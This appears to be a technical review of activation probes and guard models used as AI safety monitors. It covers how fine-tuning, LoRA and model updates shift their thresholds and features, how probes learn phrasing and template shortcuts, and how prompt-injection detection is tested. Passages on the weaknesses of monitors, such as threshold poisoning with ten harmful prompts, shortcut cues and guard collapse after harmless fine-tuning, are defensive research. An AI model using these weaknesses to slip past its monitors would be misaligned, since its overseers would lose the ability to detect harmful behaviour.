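A company that runs a probe on its deployed model may later fine-tune that model. The head v and the threshold stay the same, but the features change from F(x) to F′(x), so each score moves by v · (F′(x) − F(x)). If harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1 percent of them, raising every score by one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to about 9 percent but doesn't change ROC-AUC.

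Shire and Kim measured how the false-positive rate changed across 18 combinations of a public model update and a dataset, with thresholds set for a 1 percent rate. The rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, updating a base model to its instruction-tuned version raised the rate from 1.0 to 15.1 percent, although ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.006. In the case where the rate fell by more than half, the probe's recall also dropped, from 74 to 37 percent, again with almost no change in ROC-AUC.

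They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA. After 25 steps, the probe's false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target when the training data was general instructions and 21 times its target when it was safety data. Safety fine-tuning can therefore increase a monitoring probe's false positives more than general fine-tuning does.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that LoRA updates often worsened a frozen probe's ranking of examples as well. Across two models, four monitoring tasks and six layers, these updates reduced the probe's ROC-AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of cases. Storing the model's weights at lower precision did so in only 2 percent. Probes retrained on the new features typically recovered 98 percent of the loss, so the information was still in the features, but the old probe no longer matched it.

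None of Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs damaged the ranking at the layer they had selected, by Duan's criteria. The two studies differ in models, tasks, token pooling and choice of layer, and neither shows which difference explains the disagreement. Longer training may do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

Duan repaired probes without new labels by running the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new features back to the old ones. Judged by ROC-AUC, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false-positive rate far from its target. Recomputing the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the rate to within about 2 percent of the target. Those prompts need protection, though, because when Shire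 and Kim replaced ten of them with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

A probe on a separate backbone avoids all this as long as nobody updates that backbone, but the company then has to run a second model.

### Shortcuts on frozen features

Freezing the backbone stops a probe from reshaping the features to fit quirks in the training data, but it may not stop the probe from learning shortcuts. Wang and colleagues tested whether probes detect harmful meaning. They used last-layer features of the last token from seven models with 4 to 72 billion weights, and trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same two sources.

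The classifiers detected far fewer harmful prompts when the prompts came from new sources. Those trained on harmful questions from BeaverTails caught 12 to 43 percent of AdvBench and 11 to 31 percent of HarmBench, while those trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15 percent of either. They still labeled 79 to 95 percent of harmless prompts from a new source correctly, so they were labeling most new inputs safe. The largest models did no better than the smaller ones.

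These drops are much larger than the gap Fomin found on held-out datasets, partly because Wang and colleagues trained on data with so little variety. They also report accuracy but not ROC-AUC, so a poorly chosen threshold could account for some of the drop.

Their other experiments give clearer evidence of shortcuts. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. Most were more than 95 percent accurate on the familiar sources, so a classifier can score well there without understanding harm. This result alone doesn't show that the probes use the same cues.

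GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content in each prompt while keeping its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased them in a different style, keeping the harmless meaning, the probes flagged between 0 and 17 percent. The probes were evidently responding to how the requests were phrased. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, which suggests they relied on individual words too. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the altered prompts in much the same way.

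Three of the backbones did better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful, answering correctly at least 96 percent of the time on every dataset tested. This doesn't prove that a better head on the original features would have worked, because asking the question changes the features, as David and Fomin's results also suggest. But little in the training data would have led the probes to learn anything better than phrasing.

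### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath changed the training data to remove such shortcuts. They studied prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an AI agent uses tools for banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models. They applied the probe just before the agent acted. It was supposed to flag cases where the agent had just received a tool output containing an injected instruction.

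In the usual set-up, the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the positives in when they occur and how much text the agent has just received. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, but because position and length alone scored nearly as high, this didn't show that the probes had learned to detect injections.

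To find out, the study compares each attack with four variations at the same moment of the same task:

- a clean twin, which is the same conversation without the injection;
- a harmless look-alike, with a harmless notice inside the attack's formatting;
- a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop;
- a plain-text attack, with the attacker's request but none of the formatting.

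Only the last of these should be flagged. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as matched negatives. They also added the other moments from clean conversations, and used plain-text attacks as extra positives. The table gives the median percentage flagged across the six models at the default threshold of 0.5. The middle row in each group uses the new classifier, a regularised logistic regression, on the old data.

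| | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications seen in training** | | | | |
| Standard probe | 80 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| New classifier, standard data | 59 | 95 | 81 | 97 |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 17 | 11 | 33 | 96 |
| **New applications** | | | | |
| Standard probe | 70 | 94 | 82 | 95 |
| New classifier, standard data | 39 | 81 | 58 | 89 |
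| New classifier, matched negatives | 6 | 10 | 15 | 58 |

In familiar applications, the new data removed most of the false alarms and hardly affected detection. Each kind of negative mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. Adding only twins cut the false alarm rate on twins from 57 to 22 percent but left the rate on look-alikes at 89 percent. Adding only look-alikes cut the rate on look-alikes to 12 percent but left the rate on twins at 37 percent. These figures start slightly lower than the table's because this comparison uses a different layer. Adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding twins.

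The fix didn't fully extend to new formatting. All the harmless look-alikes in the training data used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the improved probe flagged 49 percent of them even in familiar applications. It had apparently learned to treat those templates as warning signs because it had seen them only in attacks.

In new applications, the improved probe's false alarms stayed low, but it caught only 58 percent of plain-text attacks. Part of the problem was that scores were lower overall, so fewer attacks crossed the threshold. The improved probe still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did (ROC-AUC of 0.85 versus 0.78). Results also varied widely by model. At a threshold that flags 5 percent of clean twins, the improved probe caught 96 percent of formatted attacks on Qwen3-8B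 but 31 percent on Qwen3.5-9B.

The practical benefit also depends on the threshold, because a strict one can hide a shortcut if most of the harmless outputs that trigger it score too low to be flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, with attacks in 1 percent of tool outputs, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs in familiar applications for a second check, compared with 74,000 for the improved one. Kale and Vishwanath also set thresholds to flag 1 percent of normal outputs from the training applications, and measured how many of the attacks that had fooled the agent each classifier caught. In familiar applications, the standard probe caught 79 percent and the improved one 95 percent, but the new classifier on the old data caught 91 percent. In new applications, the standard probe caught 80 percent and the improved one 82 percent. With thresholds set on the new application's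 own traffic, the standard probe caught 87 percent and the improved one 74 percent.

These results all come from one simulated environment where attackers often reuse the same account details, so the probe may detect some attacks in familiar applications by recognising those details. The study also didn't include attackers who adapt to the probe.

A classifier that used only word counts from the latest tool output also learned the formatting shortcut. In familiar applications, it flagged 81 percent of look-alikes after training on the standard data and 4 percent after training on the matched data. The shortcut therefore came from the training examples, whether or not the classifier used a language model's features. A probe on a frozen backbone can use only the cues already in the backbone's features, but these include conversation position and template style as well as the injected request.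 Which cues the probe relies on depends largely on whether the training data include examples where these cues point to different labels.

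## Training every weight and what it does to pretrained features

Unlike a probe, full fine-tuning can build new features, but it may also distort useful ones. Most arguments for freezing the backbone go back to Kumar and colleagues, who worked out how this distortion happens in a simple network and compared probing with full fine-tuning on ten image tests.

### Why only some features change

Their network is simple enough to analyse exactly. Its features are a linear function of the input, F(x) = Mx, where the matrix M comes from pretraining, and its prediction is v · Mx. It predicts a number instead of a label, and training reduces the squared error. For a training input xᵢ with the correct answer yᵢ, let eᵢ = v · Mxᵢ − yᵢ be the error. The gradient of the total loss with respect to M is

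2 Σ eᵢ v xᵢᵀ,

and each training step subtracts a small multiple of it from M. The features of any input u therefore change by a multiple of

Σ eᵢ (xᵢ · u) v.

Training changes the features of inputs that overlap with the training data. But if an input u is orthogonal to every training input, all the products xᵢ · u are zero, so the features of u stay the same however long training lasts.

Training changes the features of familiar inputs and adjusts the head to fit them. The classifier then applies the adjusted head to unfamiliar inputs, whose features have not changed. Those unchanged features would do no harm if the head had also stayed the same.

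### A worked example

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the backbone computes a single feature, 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, so M = (0.6, 0.8). The correct answer is twice this feature, or 1.2 times the first coordinate plus 1.6 times the second, so the pretrained feature is perfect for the task. The only training input is (1, 0), with the answer 1.2, and the head v starts at 0.

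Probing solves 0.6v = 1.2, which gives the true value, v = 2. It therefore correctly predicts 1.6 for the new input (0, 1).

Fine-tuning trains v and both entries of M, called f₁ and f₂. The second coordinate of the training input is 0, so f₂ stays at 0.8. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the other two weights change at the rates

dv/dt = −2e f₁ and df₁/dt = −2e v, where e = v f₁ − 1.2.

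Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by f₁ gives the same right-hand side, so v² − f₁² stays at its initial value, 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Training ends when v f₁ = 1.2. Substituting f₁ = 1.2/v gives v⁴ + 0.36v² − 1.44 = 0, so v ≈ 1.017 and f₁ ≈ 1.180. For the input (0, 1), the network predicts 1.017 × 0.8 ≈ 0.81, about half the correct 1.6. Fine-tuning fitted the training example partly by increasing v and partly by increasing f₁, but the increase in f₁ does not raise the prediction for (0, 1).

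Now let the truth be (1.2, 0.8). The training example is still (1, 0) with the answer 1.2, so both methods learn the same weights as before. This time the probe is off by 0.8 at (0, 1), while fine-tuning is off by about 0.01. The ranking depends on how good the pretrained features are for the new inputs, which we can't tell from the training data.

Fine-tuning gets a near-perfect answer here partly by luck. If the truth is (1.2, 2.4), the probe is again off by 0.8, but fine-tuning is off by 1.59. Poor features remove the probe's advantage, but they don't guarantee that fine-tuning will do better.

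The head's starting value also matters. With the original truth of (1.2, 1.6) and a head that starts at 1 instead of 0, fine-tuning predicts 1.00 at (0, 1), which is closer to the true value of 1.6. If the head starts at −1, v stays negative throughout and f₁ becomes negative too, so the network still fits the training example but predicts −1.00 at (0, 1). Engineers usually start a new head at random values, so they don't control its direction.

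### The conditions of the theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with k features. It assumes that some ideal features and an ideal head v* give the correct answer for every input, familiar or not, and that the pretrained features are within a distance ε of the ideal ones. The training inputs cover only some of the possible directions, and the test inputs cover the rest too. At every moment of fine-tuning, the mean squared error L on the test inputs then satisfies

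√L ≥ √λ × [ (c/√k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖)/(1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here w is the vector of true weights on the input coordinates, and λ is the smallest average squared size of the test inputs along any direction. The number c, between 0 and 1, is larger when all the pretrained features also respond to inputs outside the training directions. φ is the misalignment of the starting head v₀, defined by φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|.

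The bound is useful only when the bracket is positive. That requires good features (a small ε), a shift into directions the training data doesn't cover, and a head that starts far from the right one. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. Under mild further conditions, the probe's error on the test inputs becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's as ε approaches zero. On familiar data, fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct imperfect features, which a probe can't do.

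The minus sign before ε makes the guaranteed error smaller when the features are worse. It is there because errors in the features can cancel errors from fine-tuning, as they did for the truth (1.2, 0.8). Kumar and colleagues expect this to be rare.

A transformer isn't linear, and few texts are likely to be completely unrelated to everything in the training data. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derive an approximate rule for deep networks:

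change in F(x) ≈ η Σ K(x, xᵢ) v dᵢ.

In this formula, η is the learning rate and dᵢ is the label minus the predicted probability. K(x, xᵢ) measures how much the weight changes that move the features of the training example xᵢ also move the features of x. In the linear network, K reduces to the earlier product xᵢ · x. In a deep network, the features of a new attack may move a little or a lot depending on K, with no sharp line between changed and unchanged features.

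Measurements suggest the overlap is usually large. On a test with 17 animal categories, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images 89 percent as far as those of familiar ones. On satellite images, the features of unfamiliar images moved further than those of familiar ones. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small encoder, on Amazon reviews, and its features for three other sentiment datasets moved 87 to 95 percent as far as those for Amazon reviews. So unfamiliar inputs don't keep their old features in practice. Their new features may still not suit the new head, but the distance moved doesn't measure that.

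### Ten image tests

Kumar and colleagues trained image classifiers on one kind of image and tested them on another. They chose the settings using only familiar images. They tried six learning rates with three runs each, except on the large ImageNet collection, where they tried three rates with one run each. On new examples of the familiar kind, fine-tuning averaged 85.1 percent accuracy, about 2 points above probing's 82.9. On the unfamiliar images, it averaged 59.3 percent, about 7 points below probing's 66.2. The table gives the percent accuracy on each unfamiliar set.

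| Training images | Test images | Fine-tuning | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Close replica (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Another collection of similar objects (STL) | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| 30 categories, such as fruit | New subtypes of each | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| 17 animal categories | New subtypes of each | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Sketches | Photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
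| ImageNet | Close replica (ImageNetV2) | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | Art and other renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | Sketches | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | Photos that mislead classifiers | 27.8 | 45.7 |

Fine-tuning beat probing only on the two close replicas, as the theory predicts for small shifts. But probing's average lead of 7 points depends heavily on three tests where it led by 18 to 24 points. Across the other seven, its average lead was only 1.2 points. All three large gaps involved CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large and varied set of web images with text. That set probably included many photos, drawings and paintings, so CLIP's features were likely to suit the new images.

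A more direct test of feature quality used the same 17 animal categories but varied the pretrained model. With the better model, probing scored 82 percent on new subtypes and fine-tuning scored 78 percent. With an older model that scored 10 points lower on ImageNet, fine-tuning did better, scoring 71 percent to probing's 66 percent.

Kumar and colleagues also ruled out a poorly chosen stopping point as the main explanation. When they used the unfamiliar test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point for both methods, fine-tuning's average accuracy rose only to 61.3 percent, while probing reached 67.1 percent. Fine-tuning did overtake probing on the satellite images.

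For safety classifiers, the predicted advantage of probing on new attack families therefore depends on how well the backbone represents those families, which is hard to check in advance. Wang and colleagues' probes had low recall on new harmful requests. The features may have been poor, or the probes may have learned a shortcut from good features.

### Training the head first

In the theorem, the damage depends on how far the starting head is from the right one. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training a probe before changing any other weight. For a safety classifier, the steps would be:

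1. Compute the features of every training prompt with the unchanged backbone and fit v and b by logistic regression.
2. Copy v and b into the head of the network.
3. Train the head and all the backbone's weights together, usually at a lower learning rate than in ordinary fine-tuning.

The first step takes little compute, so the whole procedure takes about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. In the worked example, v would start at 2, where the training error is already zero, so nothing would change after that and the network would keep the probe's correct prediction of 1.6.

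In the image tests, training the head first averaged 85.7 percent on familiar images and 68.9 percent on unfamiliar ones, better than both ordinary fine-tuning and probing. Its largest gain over probing on unfamiliar images was on the close replica of CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 82.7 to 93.5 percent. On the 30-category test it scored 62.3 percent against 63.2 for probing, a difference within the margin of error. On the animal images, the features changed about one-twentieth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The method also beat two simpler alternatives on that dataset, penalising changes to the weights and giving the head a higher learning rate.

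The method also keeps the probe's mistakes. When the truth in the worked example is (1.2, 0.8), the probe's error stays at 0.8 through the second stage, because the probe already fits the training example exactly. A real classifier with a logistic loss would keep changing slightly, since its loss never reaches exactly zero. But Fomin's probes already ranked familiar prompts almost perfectly, so a second stage on the same data may do little to remove a shortcut the probe has learned.

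Tomihari and Sato found that head-first training also protects features because probing produces a much longer head vector v. Under their rule, the features change in proportion to the length of v, but the score changes in proportion to the length squared. A head ten times as long can therefore change the score by the same amount while moving the features a tenth as far. On Amazon reviews, probing increased the head's length from about 1 to 120, and the features then moved about a ninth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning.

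Some of that reduction may come from the learning rate, which was ten times lower for head-first training on this dataset. But a separate experiment supports the explanation based on length. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before training the other weights, longer heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features.

Smaller changes didn't bring much better accuracy. The table shows results for RoBERTa after training on Amazon reviews, in percent, averaged over five seeds.

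| | Amazon (familiar) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Head first, then all weights | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Head first, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

Head-first training beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of the three unfamiliar datasets, but only by about a point, no more than the typical variation between seeds. Adding a head-first stage to LoRA made it worse on all three. Probing had the lowest accuracy of the five methods on familiar reviews and on two of the unfamiliar sets, and was about 16 points behind full fine-tuning on SST-5. These results conflict with the image tests, perhaps because RoBERTa's frozen features suit sentiment poorly. Its probe was almost 6 points behind full fine-tuning on familiar reviews, compared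 with an average of 2 in the image tests.

A long head also makes the classifier overconfident. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments, dividing the scores v · F(x) + b by a constant chosen on validation data mostly fixed this. For a safety classifier with two labels, this rescaling doesn't change how it ranks prompts, so an engineer who sets the threshold from harmless prompts can skip it unless they want to interpret the scores as probabilities.

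### New heads and adaptive attacks on text classifiers

The random starting head may also make a classifier easier to attack. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned RoBERTa in several ways, then ran attacks that search for small changes to a text that reverse the prediction. These attacks are adaptive, but the classifiers answered yes-or-no questions or sorted news by topic, which are not safety tasks.

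The usual set-up adds a dense layer of 768 by 768 weights and an output layer to RoBERTa, both starting at random values. On the yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), this classifier was 80.6 percent accurate on normal text but only 28.2 percent under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Raman and colleagues compared it with versions with fewer random starting weights or none. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler in percent.

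| Head | Yes-or-no questions | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random dense layer and random output layer | 28.2 | 42.8 |
| Random dense layer, output layer from a probe | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| Random output layer only | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Output layer from a probe only | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Pretrained word-prediction layer, no new weights | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Filling in a blank, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Filling in a blank, four templates | 42.9 | 51.4 |

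The classifiers in the last two rows instead add a template, a phrase with a missing word, to the input and use the pretrained word-prediction layer to choose between words that stand for the labels. With four templates, the classifier averages the scores from all four.

Raman and colleagues conclude that random weights in the head are one cause of the weakness. The table supports this, but the large dense layer seems to be the main problem. Without that layer, an output layer taken from a probe does no better than a random one. Training the head first helped only when the dense layer was present. On the yes-or-no questions, much of the advantage of filling in a blank came from using four templates instead of one.

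When Raman and colleagues used arbitrary names such as "jack" and "john" as the label words, accuracy under attack on the yes-or-no questions was 42.1 percent, almost the same as with meaningful words. This is harder to explain by the starting head alone, because there is no reason to expect a head made from two arbitrary names to align well with the task. Raman and colleagues suggest instead that filling in blanks resembles pretraining, so the network needs to change less. The method gave no advantage in networks that had never been pretrained.

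The accuracy figures probably overstate the classifiers' weakness, because some attacks change what a text means. Graduate students' accuracy fell from 85 percent on original passages to 74 percent on altered ones.

Raman and colleagues also trained on each of five sentiment datasets and tested on the other four. Over these 20 combinations, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 86.7 percent, head-first training 87.4 percent and filling in a blank 89.2 percent. Head-first training beat ordinary fine-tuning in 17 of the 20 combinations, usually by a small margin.

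These results are a reason to avoid putting a large random head on an encoder. A decoder that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't have this problem, because its head comes from two pretrained word vectors. It is an open question whether avoiding such a head also makes guards harder to jailbreak, since swapping words in a news article is very different from wrapping a harmful request in role play.

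### Guards that deteriorate after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage a classifier that already works. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) further trained three existing guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, to imitate a company adapting a guard to its own field with harmless data.

They measured how well each guard's final-layer features separated harmful from harmless prompts. The score is the distance between the two groups' average features divided by the sum of the spreads within the groups. They also counted how many of 20 harmful prompts each guard refused.

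| | Granite Guardian | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation before | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Separation after | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| Distance between averages before | 12.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Distance between averages after | 0.0 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Refusals before, out of 20 | 17 | 1 | 7 |
| Refusals after, out of 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Separation disappeared in Granite Guardian and fell by about a quarter in Llama Guard 3. In WildGuard, the group averages moved closer together, but each group also became less spread out, so the separation score rose slightly even though refusals fell.

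Hossain and colleagues used QLoRA rather than full fine-tuning. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that stores the frozen backbone at 4-bit precision, and they applied it at rank 8 to all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The study therefore can't show that full fine-tuning damages guards more than LoRA does. It suggests that training few weights doesn't by itself protect a guard, although how much a model forgets under LoRA also depends on the LoRA settings.

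The refusal counts are weak evidence about classification because they come from a program that searched the output for refusal words, while a guard model is meant to output a label. Llama Guard 3 "refused" only one of the 20 prompts before the extra training, and its count rose afterwards even though its separation fell. A better test would compare recall before and after the extra training at a fixed false-positive rate.

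Granite Guardian's complete collapse also needs to be replicated. Training consisted of only about 190 updates at a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA. A distance of exactly zero means harmful and harmless prompts had the same average features. Training may have damaged the features, but a numerical fault in the run could also produce a zero, and the study gives no results from other seeds.

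Studies of general chat models found less damage to the features. In *DataShield* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable after fine-tuning on harmless data, and the models became less safe because they complied more readily. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that a probe trained before fine-tuning usually still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, although its original threshold often failed. Guards may be more fragile than chat models, as Hossain and colleagues argue, but the studies also used different training and measurements.

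To limit the damage, Hossain and colleagues added a penalty for moving the features of a small set of harmful and harmless prompts along the directions that separate the two groups. Granite Guardian then kept a separation score of 0.55 and refused 15 of the 20 harmful prompts. But they measured separation on the same prompts the penalty used, so the score may overstate how well the protection extends to other prompts.

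Fine-tuning on safety data can improve the features, but it can also increase false positives. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) trained guards to catch harmful requests that a chat model had answered. Before training, these requests scored 0.72 standard deviations lower on the guard's internal measure of harm than requests the model had refused. Training reduced the gap to 0.12, and the guard flagged 95 percent of the answered requests. But it also flagged nearly 10 percent of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with at most 4 percent for guards without this training. Adding harmless examples with alarming words and penalizing changes to the scores of harmless prompts halved the false-positive rate to 4.8 percent, but recall on persuasion attacks fell by 13 points.

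## Setting up low-rank adaptation and what it preserves

Fine-tuning on harmless data with LoRA at rank 8 damaged the guards that Hossain and colleagues tested. Engineers often expect LoRA to leave the pretrained features mostly intact because it trains so few weights, but how far it moves them depends on which layers it adapts, the rank r, the scale s and the learning rate.

### Layers and rank

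LoRA changes nothing before the first layer it adapts, so adapting only the last few layers leaves all earlier features unchanged. Within each layer, the feed-forward blocks matter most for learning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming tasks with LoRA on the attention matrices, the feed-forward matrices or both. Attention alone did worst, and most of the gain from adapting both came from the feed-forward matrices. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found the same in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), where attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA at rank 128, although each trains about 250 million weights.

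Thinking Machines' explanation involves K, the quantity in Tomihari and Sato's rule that measures how much training on one input moves the features of another. Every trained weight contributes to K, so the layers with the most weights dominate it. When LoRA adapts all layers, K is roughly the same as in full fine-tuning. If so, LoRA on every layer should at first move the features of unfamiliar inputs about as much as full fine-tuning does. This set-up best matches full fine-tuning's accuracy, but it also gives the least reason to expect milder feature distortion.

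LoRA needs a high rank for difficult tasks. In Biderman and colleagues' instruction training on code, models trained with LoRA solved 35.8 percent of test problems at rank 16, 41.7 percent at rank 64 and 49.8 percent at rank 256, which matched the 49.7 percent from full fine-tuning.

A safety classifier probably needs a much lower rank. Thinking Machines compare the information in the training data with the number of trained weights, citing an estimate that networks can store about two bits per weight. A safe-or-unsafe label carries at most one bit, so the labels of Fomin's 105,000 prompts carry at most 105,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B trains 3 million weights, which could store roughly 6 million bits by that estimate. Even a very low rank can therefore store the labels, though training may not find a good solution.

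Extra rank may also increase forgetting. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) analysed a two-layer network that learns one task in full and then a second through LoRA. Performance on the second task stopped improving once the rank matched the number of features the task required, but forgetting of the first task kept increasing with rank.

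### Scale and learning rate

The effect of rank on the features also depends on the scale and the learning rate. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed one layer with n inputs and n outputs, using the usual random A and zero B. They assumed an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, a simplified version of Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. For a learning rate η, each step changes the layer's output by an amount on the order of

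max(ηsr, η²srn).

If the scaling factor s is constant, a higher rank r moves the features further. With the original convention, s = a/r, the movement doesn't depend on rank. With s = a/√r, it still grows with √r. So if a study finds more feature change at higher rank, its scaling convention may be the cause.

The formula also implies that, with constant s, quadrupling the rank should cut the best learning rate by about half, while with s = a/r the best rate should stay roughly the same. Chen and colleagues tested both predictions on language, image and multimodal models and found that they broadly held.

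Under Adam, the first update is proportional to the scale times the learning rate for B. At rank 16 and the same learning rate, Alderete and colleagues' scaling convention therefore makes the first update four times as large as the original convention does. Biderman and colleagues recommend the original convention with a = 2r, which gives s = 2 at every rank. They found this crucial at high ranks, because training became unstable when they raised the learning rate to compensate for a small scale.

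Thinking Machines tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's best learning rate was about 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. For runs of up to about 100 steps, preliminary results suggested a ratio of about 15, because the adapter's B matrix starts at zero and the adapter has little effect at first.

A poorly chosen learning rate can reduce accuracy more than the choice of LoRA method. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared plain LoRA with nine newer variants, tuning the learning rate for each. The best results were usually within 1 to 2 percentage points of each other. When only the learning rate changed, plain LoRA's mathematics accuracy on one small model rose from 17.5 percent to 20.5 percent, then fell to 1.5 percent at a higher rate. Of the 64 earlier LoRA papers they reviewed, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. Their experiments show that plain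 LoRA can compete with its variants, but they don't show that it matches full fine-tuning, which wasn't tested.

Alderete and colleagues found that the preset learning rate lowered a safety classifier's balanced accuracy by 3.4 points with LoRA but only 0.2 points with full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, using the best learning rate for each. On instruction and reasoning data, LoRA learned as well per example as full fine-tuning if it adapted all layers and had enough weights for the amount of data. It sometimes did worse with large batches, and raising the rank didn't fix this. These results measure loss on data like the training data, so they are only weak evidence of how LoRA handles unfamiliar inputs.

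### What LoRA does to an input unlike the training data

In the linear network of Kumar and colleagues, full fine-tuning didn't change the features of inputs orthogonal to every training input. LoRA can change these features, even in a single layer.

Take a layer with weight matrix W and fixed inputs xᵢ, and let u be an input orthogonal to every xᵢ. Under plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning leaves Wu unchanged, for the same reason as in that network. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on xᵢ. At each step, LoRA subtracts

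ηs Σ gᵢ (Axᵢ)ᵀ from B and ηs Σ (Bᵀgᵢ) xᵢᵀ from A.

Every change to A ends in some xᵢᵀ, so it has no effect on u, and Au keeps its starting value A₀u. But B moves away from zero. After any number of steps, the layer's output on u has therefore changed by

sBA₀u.

This is usually not zero, because orthogonal vectors generally don't stay orthogonal after the random matrix A₀ compresses them. Relatedly, *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) shows that when A is frozen, LoRA's update is approximately the full fine-tuning update plus a random term that depends on A₀. For u, the full fine-tuning update is zero, so only the random term remains.

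Suppose there is a single training input x, u has the same norm as x, and A₀ has independent normal entries. The first step then typically moves the output on u about 1/√r times as far as the output on x, which is a quarter as far at rank 16 and a sixteenth at rank 256. With many training inputs, their effects on the output on u may add up or partly cancel.

Using the numbers from the earlier worked example, let W = (0.6, 0.8), fix the head at 1 and train on the input (1, 0) with the answer 1.2. Full fine-tuning changes W to (1.2, 0.8), so the output on (0, 1) stays at 0.8. For LoRA, take r = 1, s = 1, b = 0 and A₀ = (1, 0.5). Under gradient flow, b² − a₁² stays at −1, where a₁ is the first entry of A, and training ends when ba₁ = 0.6, which gives b ≈ 0.53 and a₁ ≈ 1.13. The second entry of A is still 0.5, so the output on (0, 1) rises by 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27, to about 1.07. If that entry had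 started at −0.5, the output would have fallen to about 0.53.

Both LoRA runs fit the training example perfectly. The random starting matrix determines which way the unfamiliar input moves, since nothing in the data does. The limit on rank has no effect here because a matrix with one row can't have a rank above 1 anyway.

In larger layers, LoRA's low rank limits the number of directions in which the output can change, but not the size of the change, and the output still changes for most inputs. At rank 16 in a layer with 1,024-dimensional inputs, the inputs for which LoRA leaves the output unchanged form a space of at least 1,008 dimensions, but a real input is very unlikely to lie exactly in that space.

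An engineer can choose A₀ to preserve the model's features for particular inputs. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) collects the layer inputs that general-knowledge text produces and starts the adapter in directions nearly orthogonal to them. A₀u is then close to zero for this kind of text, so its features should barely change at first. The method can preserve the features of a new attack only if the attack produces layer inputs similar to the collected ones.

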